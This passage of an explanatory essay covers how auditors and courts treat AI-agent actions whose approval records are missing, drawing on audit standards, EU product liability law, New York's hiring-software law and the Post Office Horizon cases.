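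Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, studied personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. The bank could observe repayment only if it approved an application and the applicant accepted the terms. An analysis that ignored hidden differences between funded and unfunded applications suggested that a standard credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how large those differences would have to be for this gap in accuracy to disappear. They call this the "breakdown" level, and readers can judge whether differences that large are plausible.

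An auditor can do a similar calculation for the March emails. If the firm's limit is 5%, the firm exceeded it only if at least 39 of the 88 emails with unknown outcomes (44%) were breaches. That would be surprising if the outcomes are unknown for reasons unrelated to whether the emails were breaches, but quite possible if all 88 went out while the approval server was down.

A lender can learn how refused applicants would behave by approving a few of them at random. If it had approved 30 of the 300 this way, their repayments would give an estimate for the rest. The lender loses money if they default, and courts could hardly release defendants they consider dangerous just to get better data. Where such a trial isn't acceptable, an honest report gives a range and states the assumptions behind it.

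### How financial auditors count items they can't test

Financial auditors often test a sample of transactions and find that the documents for some of them have disappeared. Their *tests of controls* check whether a safeguard such as an approval worked, and their *tests of details* check whether the amounts in the accounts are correct. A *deviation* is a case where staff or software did not carry out the control as prescribed.

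International Standard on Auditing 530 covers samples, including selected items that can't be tested. Under the Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), an auditor who can't apply either the planned procedure or a suitable alternative to an item "shall treat that item as a deviation from the prescribed control" or, in a test of details, as a misstatement. The standard gives lost documents as an example of why the planned procedure might be impossible. The UK edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), has the same wording.

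The US equivalent for audits of public companies is PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which is slightly less strict about controls. If the auditor can't test a selected item, the auditor should consider why and "should ordinarily consider those selected items to be deviations" when evaluating the sample. For tests of details, the auditor may leave an item unexamined if counting it as misstated wouldn't change the conclusion, but should consider other procedures if it would. The same reasoning applies when comparing both ends of a range with the firm's limit.

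These rules will probably stay in place for now. The international board is revising standards 330, 500 and 520, according to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), although related amendments could affect others. The US amendments that take effect in December 2026 change a different paragraph of AS 2315.

The rule can decide the result of a test. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor will tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and tests 60 items. If there are no deviations, the auditor may rely on the control, a result that agrees with the rule of three. If there are two or more, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be too high. Suppose the auditor finds approvals for 58 of 60 emails, and the records for the other two no longer exist. If the auditor leaves those two out, there are no deviations in 58 items, and the control appears to work. If the auditor counts them as deviations, there are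 two in 60, and more testing may be needed.

This strictness suits a test of a documented control because the auditor is deciding whether to rely on it. If an approval leaves nothing to inspect, the auditor has no basis for relying on the control in that case, even if someone did approve. The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. The PCAOB explains that an auditor who wrongly judges a control to be weak will ordinarily do extra testing, which makes the audit less efficient but still effective. Wrongly relying on a weak control may lead the auditor to miss a serious error in the accounts.

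Counting an item as a deviation doesn't prove that anything improper happened. The PCAOB notes that a payment with no evidence of the required approval may still be properly authorised and recorded. An auditor who counts the 38 unverifiable emails as deviations can therefore write "we did not obtain evidence that the approval control operated for these emails", but not "the agent sent these emails without approval".

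The rule also applies only to items that the auditor selected and was unable to test. The auditor could have checked the 50 remaining March emails, so looking them up in the log would be better than calling them deviations. The rule also doesn't cover a selected cheque that the firm had properly cancelled. ISA 530 requires the auditor to replace it with another item, because no payment needed authorising.

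After counting the deviations, the auditor has to investigate their cause. ISA 530 suggests looking for a common feature, such as a location or a period, and extending the test to every item that shares it, including items outside the sample.

No treatment of unknown outcomes can correct a wrong total. The PCAOB warns that auditors can't find omitted transactions by sampling the recorded ones. If the agent sent another 200 emails that aren't on any list, N is 1,200 instead of 1,000, and the true breach rate could lie outside the range. Under ISA 530, auditors are expected to obtain evidence that the list they sample from is complete.

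### A model table and three findings

The table below shows the March results for the version of the example in which a migration destroyed part of the log. It also includes 140 internal emails, which the rule doesn't cover. The total excludes them because counting them would lower the bottom of the range from 1.2% to 1.1% without any change in the firm's conduct.

| Outcome | Emails | Basis | Next step |
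|---|---|---|---|
| Found and in order | 900 | Valid approval in the server's log | None |
| Found and out of order | 0 | | |
| Checked and absent | 12 | No approval in a log that is complete for the whole approval period | The firm explains each email |
| Unverifiable | 38 | The migration destroyed the log for the afternoon of 9 March | The IT team looks for a backup |
| Never checked | 50 | The auditor ran out of time | The auditor checks them before the firm deletes the log on 30 June |
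| **Total covered by the rule** | **1,000** | Mail gateway's list of external deliveries | |
| Not applicable | 140 | Internal recipients only | None |
| **Breach rate** | **1.2% to 10%** | 12 proven breaches and 88 unknowns | |

The written findings should also distinguish between absent, unverifiable and never-checked outcomes. They should avoid the phrase "no evidence of", because it can make even a proven breach sound like a record-keeping problem.

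| State | Misleading version | Accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and absent | "We found no evidence of approval for 12 emails." | "The agent sent 12 emails without the required approval. The approval log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved them, and it contains no approval for any of them." |
| Unverifiable | "We found no evidence of a breach in 38 emails affected by a system migration." | "We could not determine whether anyone approved 38 emails, because a migration destroyed the approval log for the afternoon of 9 March. We found no copy in the approvers' mailboxes." |
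| Never checked | "We have no evidence of problems with the remaining 50 emails." | "We did not check 50 emails because we ran out of time. The log still exists, and the firm will delete it on 30 June." |

A summary for managers can combine the figures: "At least 12 of the 1,000 emails went out without approval, and up to 88 others may have. We can check 50 of those now." If it has room for only one number, "at least 12" is safer than "1.2%", because readers can see that the count may rise.

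## Who should bear the cost of an unknown outcome

A manager who learns that 38 emails are unverifiable still has to decide whether to warn the recipients, fix the server or switch the agent off. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened, but doesn't answer the question. Accountants, courts and legislators have had to answer it, mostly with one of three default rules. The table shows how each rule applies to the insurer's email, for which a migration destroyed the relevant hour of the approval log.

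| Default rule | Treatment of the email | Who loses if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Count the unknown against the operator | Breach | The insurer, if someone did approve the email |
| Report the unknown separately | Unverifiable | Nobody is wrongly accused or cleared, but anyone harmed has to wait |
| Presume that the system worked | Pass | Anyone harmed by an email that nobody approved |

### Counting the unknown against the operator

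Suppose a regulator fines firms £10,000 for each email that an agent sent without approval, and nothing for a missing log. A manager who discovers one unapproved email can save the firm £10,000 by deleting the log before the auditor arrives. If the regulator also fines the firm £10,000 for each email whose approval can't be verified, deleting the log saves nothing. This second rule also puts the cost of lost logs on the firm, which is best placed to prevent them because it chooses the storage and backups.

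The main objection is that the rule also punishes honest failures. In the earlier example of a ledger that lost some entries, a person had approved 96 of the 106 emails with no approval on record. At £10,000 each, the fines would come to £1,060,000, of which £960,000 would be for breaches that never happened. The staff who approved those 96 emails would also be accused of skipping a check they had carried out.

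Operators that face fines for missing records might invent the records, for example by writing an approval after the event. This is less likely to work if a separate person or system keeps the approval log.

Supporters can answer much of this by making the rule a presumption that the operator can rebut with other evidence, and by limiting it to records the operator had a duty to keep. The standard on audit sampling is also limited in this way. It counts an untestable item as a deviation from the control, but does not treat this as proof that anything improper happened.

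The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 contains a presumption of this kind for people harmed by defective products, including software. It works like this:

1. The injured person claims compensation in court and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. At that person's request, the court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
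3. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The defendant may rebut the presumption.

If the software in an insulin pump gives a patient an overdose and the manufacturer defies a court order to hand over the dosing log, the court will presume that the pump was defective. The patient still has to prove the injury and show that the defect caused it, although the directive has other presumptions that can help when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

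The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how courts will apply the presumption. Its wording covers a withheld log more clearly than a lost one. If a migration destroyed the dosing log, the manufacturer can argue that the log was no longer at its disposal. A manufacturer might therefore do better by keeping no log than by keeping one and refusing to produce it, unless a separate law requires it to create and retain logs.

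The directive also covers only certain harms, mainly death, injury, and damage to private property or data. If a lender's software wrongly refused an applicant, the directive wouldn't help them, because financial loss alone doesn't qualify.

### Reporting the unknown separately

Financial auditors often report on companies whose records they could not fully examine. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who can't give a clean opinion chooses one of three *modified opinions*. The choice depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and on how *pervasive* the effects are, according to XRB, which issues the New Zealand edition.

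| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is *material* if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)*, its effects are *pervasive* if they spread beyond specific parts of the accounts, could involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts. In a *disclaimer*, the auditor declines to give any opinion on the accounts as a whole.

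An auditor could apply the same test to the March emails. Once someone has checked the 50 that the auditor left out, the gap affects only 38 emails, which the auditor can list. A qualified opinion would fit, stating that the firm followed its rule apart from the proven breaches and the possible effects of the lost afternoon. If a fault had instead dropped log entries at unpredictable times all month, any missing approval could be either a breach or a lost record, and the auditor would have little choice but to disclaim an opinion.

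An auditor who reports only the word "qualified" hides whether the problem is a known error or missing evidence. Financial auditors show the difference in their opinions by writing "except for the effects of" for an error and "except for the possible effects of" for missing evidence. AI auditors who adopt the format should use the same wording.

The standard is stricter when a company's managers restrict the auditor's access. The auditor must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practical and lawful, or otherwise disclaim an opinion. Losing one source doesn't limit the audit if the auditor can get enough evidence from another.

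Reporting unknowns separately is the most accurate of the three rules because the auditor neither accuses nor clears anyone without evidence. Its weakness is that it can let people put off a decision. The insurer's auditor could write "unverifiable" every year while the agent kept sending email and nobody repaired the log.

In finance, a modified opinion often has consequences that the auditor doesn't have to impose. For example, a bank's loan terms may require a clean opinion, which gives a company a reason to fix its records even if nobody has proved an error. An AI audit could create the same incentive, but only if a contract, a regulator or the operator's own policy specifies what happens after an "unverifiable" result.

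### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law sets no default for how to treat a missing record. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

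The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement. In practice, each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. An employer that decides its tool doesn't qualify doesn't have to publish anything or explain why.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They found no published audit for the other 373 employers, which might have used no automated tool, used one that the law doesn't cover, or broken the law. The researchers could not tell a breach from an exemption from the outside, and they called this situation "null compliance".

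The method in the previous section puts the share of employers that unlawfully failed to publish an audit anywhere from 0% to 95%. None of the three defaults would have produced a good answer from the same websites. Treating every employer without a published audit as in breach would have produced 373 allegations, including some against employers that don't use such software, while presuming compliance would have produced none. Reporting 373 unknowns would have been accurate but would not have helped the city decide which employers to investigate.

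A better record would have helped more than any default. If the law required every employer to publish a short signed statement, such as "we use no tool covered by Local Law 144", silence would be a breach. Some statements might be false, but an inspector could check them and hold the employer responsible for them. The burden on an honest employer would be small.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. An applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved, so there would probably be few complaints even if breaches were common. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of this enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.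 The department's low count was weak evidence that employers were complying, even though the auditors' cases were not proven breaches.

### Presuming that the system worked

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Expert Witness Institute explains that if someone shows that the software may not have been working properly, the party relying on its output must prove that it was.

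The law used to take the opposite position. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry's main worry about restoring the requirement is that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working. Phones, cameras and payment systems produce evidence in many trials, and most of it is probably sound.

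This argument is weaker than it looks, because disputed records aren't typical. Suppose a company's software produces 10,000 branch balances, of which 20 show money missing. In ten cases staff stole the money, and in the other ten a software fault caused a false shortfall. The software is right 99.9% of the time, but half of the shortfalls are false. A court that hears only about the shortfalls can't rely on the 99.9% figure.

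The best-known example of the harm is the Post Office's prosecution of its subpostmasters, who run local branches. The subpostmasters used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, which showed shortfalls that were often not real. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon (Mayer Brown, 2025). Parliament quashed the convictions through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024.

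How much the presumption contributed is less certain. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) states that lawyers apparently did not invoke it in the Horizon cases, though it still affected them. In Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a member of the House of Lords cites Paul Marshall, a barrister who acted for many subpostmasters, as explaining that defendants had to account to the jury for the problems with Horizon when all they could do was point to the shortfalls. These accounts are compatible, because if a court starts by trusting the computer, the defendant needs evidence of a fault whether or not the prosecutor mentions the presumption.

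The Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. According to the Computer Weekly article, the party without access to the system had to explain how it was unreliable, while the party with access had no similar duty to reveal the system's faults. Often no one had checked whether Horizon had worked correctly in a particular branch, and the presumption let a court proceed as if someone had.

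The burden gets heavier with time. In a debate on 10 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish described the cases arising from Capture, an earlier Post Office system that depended on floppy disks. When he first raised the problem, the Post Office had no information about Capture, so campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. Even so, the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting for the result.

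Supporters of the presumption can reply that it is only a starting point and that a defendant can ask the court to order disclosure, but the defendant has to know what to ask for. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it. An auditor who presumes that an approval server works leaves the people affected by the agent's emails with the same problem.

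### Reform in England and abroad

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and closed the consultation that April. In February 2026, as Parallel Parliament records, several peers proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have put the burden back on prosecutors. They returned in March with a milder version, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence in any of three situations:

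- nobody challenged it
- in the court's view, nobody could reasonably challenge it
- the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable

This would have spared prosecutors having to prove that every phone and camera worked, but required an answer once a reasonable dispute arose. The peers withdrew the amendment. One of them, Lord Arbuthnot, told the House that a meeting with the minister had given him the impression that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases (the speech is on Parallel Parliament). The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026.

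The new rules may take some time. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026), from a meeting ten days after the debate, contain no item on computer evidence. The chair expected a separate review of the criminal courts to occupy the committee for months.

Any reform may also leave out many of the records auditors use. According to EWI, the ministry wants to cover evidence that software generates and exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. A Horizon balance clearly counts as generated because the software calculated it, but an approval log could count as either generated or recorded.

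Lord Arbuthnot answered the worry about cost with the minister's own research. The minister had written to him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Lord Arbuthnot argued that criminal justice in those countries had continued to function. This is a fair reply to the claim that stricter rules are unworkable, but it doesn't show what the rules cost or how many faults they catch.

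Stricter rules can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes a proposed US rule under which machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the same reliability tests as expert testimony. Critics objected that parties would need expensive specialists, which would favour those with more money. In June 2026 the committee responsible sent the proposal back for further study. A subpostmaster who wanted to use a bank's computer records to prove her innocence might struggle to meet such a standard. The burden should therefore depend on who controls the system as well as on who presents its output.

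### Separating the verdict from its consequences

Much of the disagreement arises because each default has to settle several questions at once: what happened, whether the operator kept proper records, whether the system may keep running, and who should fix any problems. An auditor and an operator can answer these questions separately.

The insurer's email stays "unverifiable", the lost log is a separate finding, and the possible harm determines what the agent may do in the meantime. This avoids accusing anyone of an unproven breach, but the insurer still has to act. Whether it also removes the incentive to lose logs depends on the penalties.

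Let P be the fine for each proven breach, L the fine for losing a log, and k the number of breaches that the operator knows the log would reveal. If nobody can prove that the loss was deliberate, the operator saves money by losing the log whenever

L < k × P

If the penalty for a breach (P) is £10,000 and the penalty for lost records (L) is £1,000, an operator that knows of a single breach saves money by deleting the records. Setting L high enough to deter every deliberate loss would punish honest failures as severely as the rule that counts all unknowns against the operator. A regulator could instead vary L with the operator's conduct. An insurer that tested its backups and reported the failed migration the same day might pay nothing, while one that ignored warnings about the server might pay as much as it would for several breaches. A skilful operator could still disguise a deletion as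 an accident, so this approach works best when a second writer keeps a copy of the records, which makes deletion pointless.

This penalty should apply only to unverifiable outcomes. An operator who supplied a complete log isn't responsible if the auditor runs out of time. Whoever decided to leave items out of the audit should pay for checking them.

### Deciding whether the agent may carry on

The operator can use the range of possible breach rates to decide whether to restrict the agent. Let p be the breach rate, H the average harm from each unapproved email, and C the cost of holding an email until someone confirms its approval. If holding emails prevents the harm, it is worth doing when p × H is greater than C, or

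p > C/H

In the March audit, p was between 1.2% and 10%. If we use invented costs and set C at £1 per email, the decision depends on what the agent sends.

| Kind of email | Harm if unapproved (H) | Hold emails if p is above (C/H) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting reminders | £5 | 20% | Let the agent carry on |
| Price quotations | £40 | 2.5% | Depends on the unknown emails |
| Clients' documents | £500 | 0.2% | Hold every email |

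The unknowns affect the decision only for price quotations. The operator could hold those for a few days while the auditor checks the remaining emails and the IT team looks for a backup. The calculation assumes that the range applies to all three kinds of email and that April will resemble March. If the approval server is still faulty, the true rate could be higher.

Zhao suggests a permanent version of this safeguard, in which the mail gateway checks for a valid grant before it delivers an email. If the gateway can't confirm a grant, it could hold the email. Counting an unknown against the operator does much less harm at this stage than in an audit months later, because a mistake usually just delays an email, and nobody has to be accused of anything.

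Stopping every automated action can also cause harm. If an insurer switches off its claims software because part of the review log is missing, people who are owed money will wait longer for it. The insurer could instead let the software keep paying claims and hold only the refusals for a claims handler to review. For past refusals whose review records are lost, it could offer a new review at its own expense, so that claimants get a proper decision without having to prove what the lost records contained.

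In the debate on English evidence law, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, similarly proposed three tiers of scrutiny depending on the type of system. Courts could then examine complex software closely without holding a trial within a trial over simple devices such as digital clocks.

The operator has an incentive to set H low, especially when the harm falls on other people. The operator and the people affected, or a regulator acting for them, should therefore agree on the values before anyone sees the audit results. They should also set a deadline so that a temporary hold doesn't continue indefinitely. For example, if the IT team hasn't found the missing records within 30 days, the emails stay classed as unverifiable, and the agent may send clients' documents unsupervised again only after its approval log passes a test for completeness.
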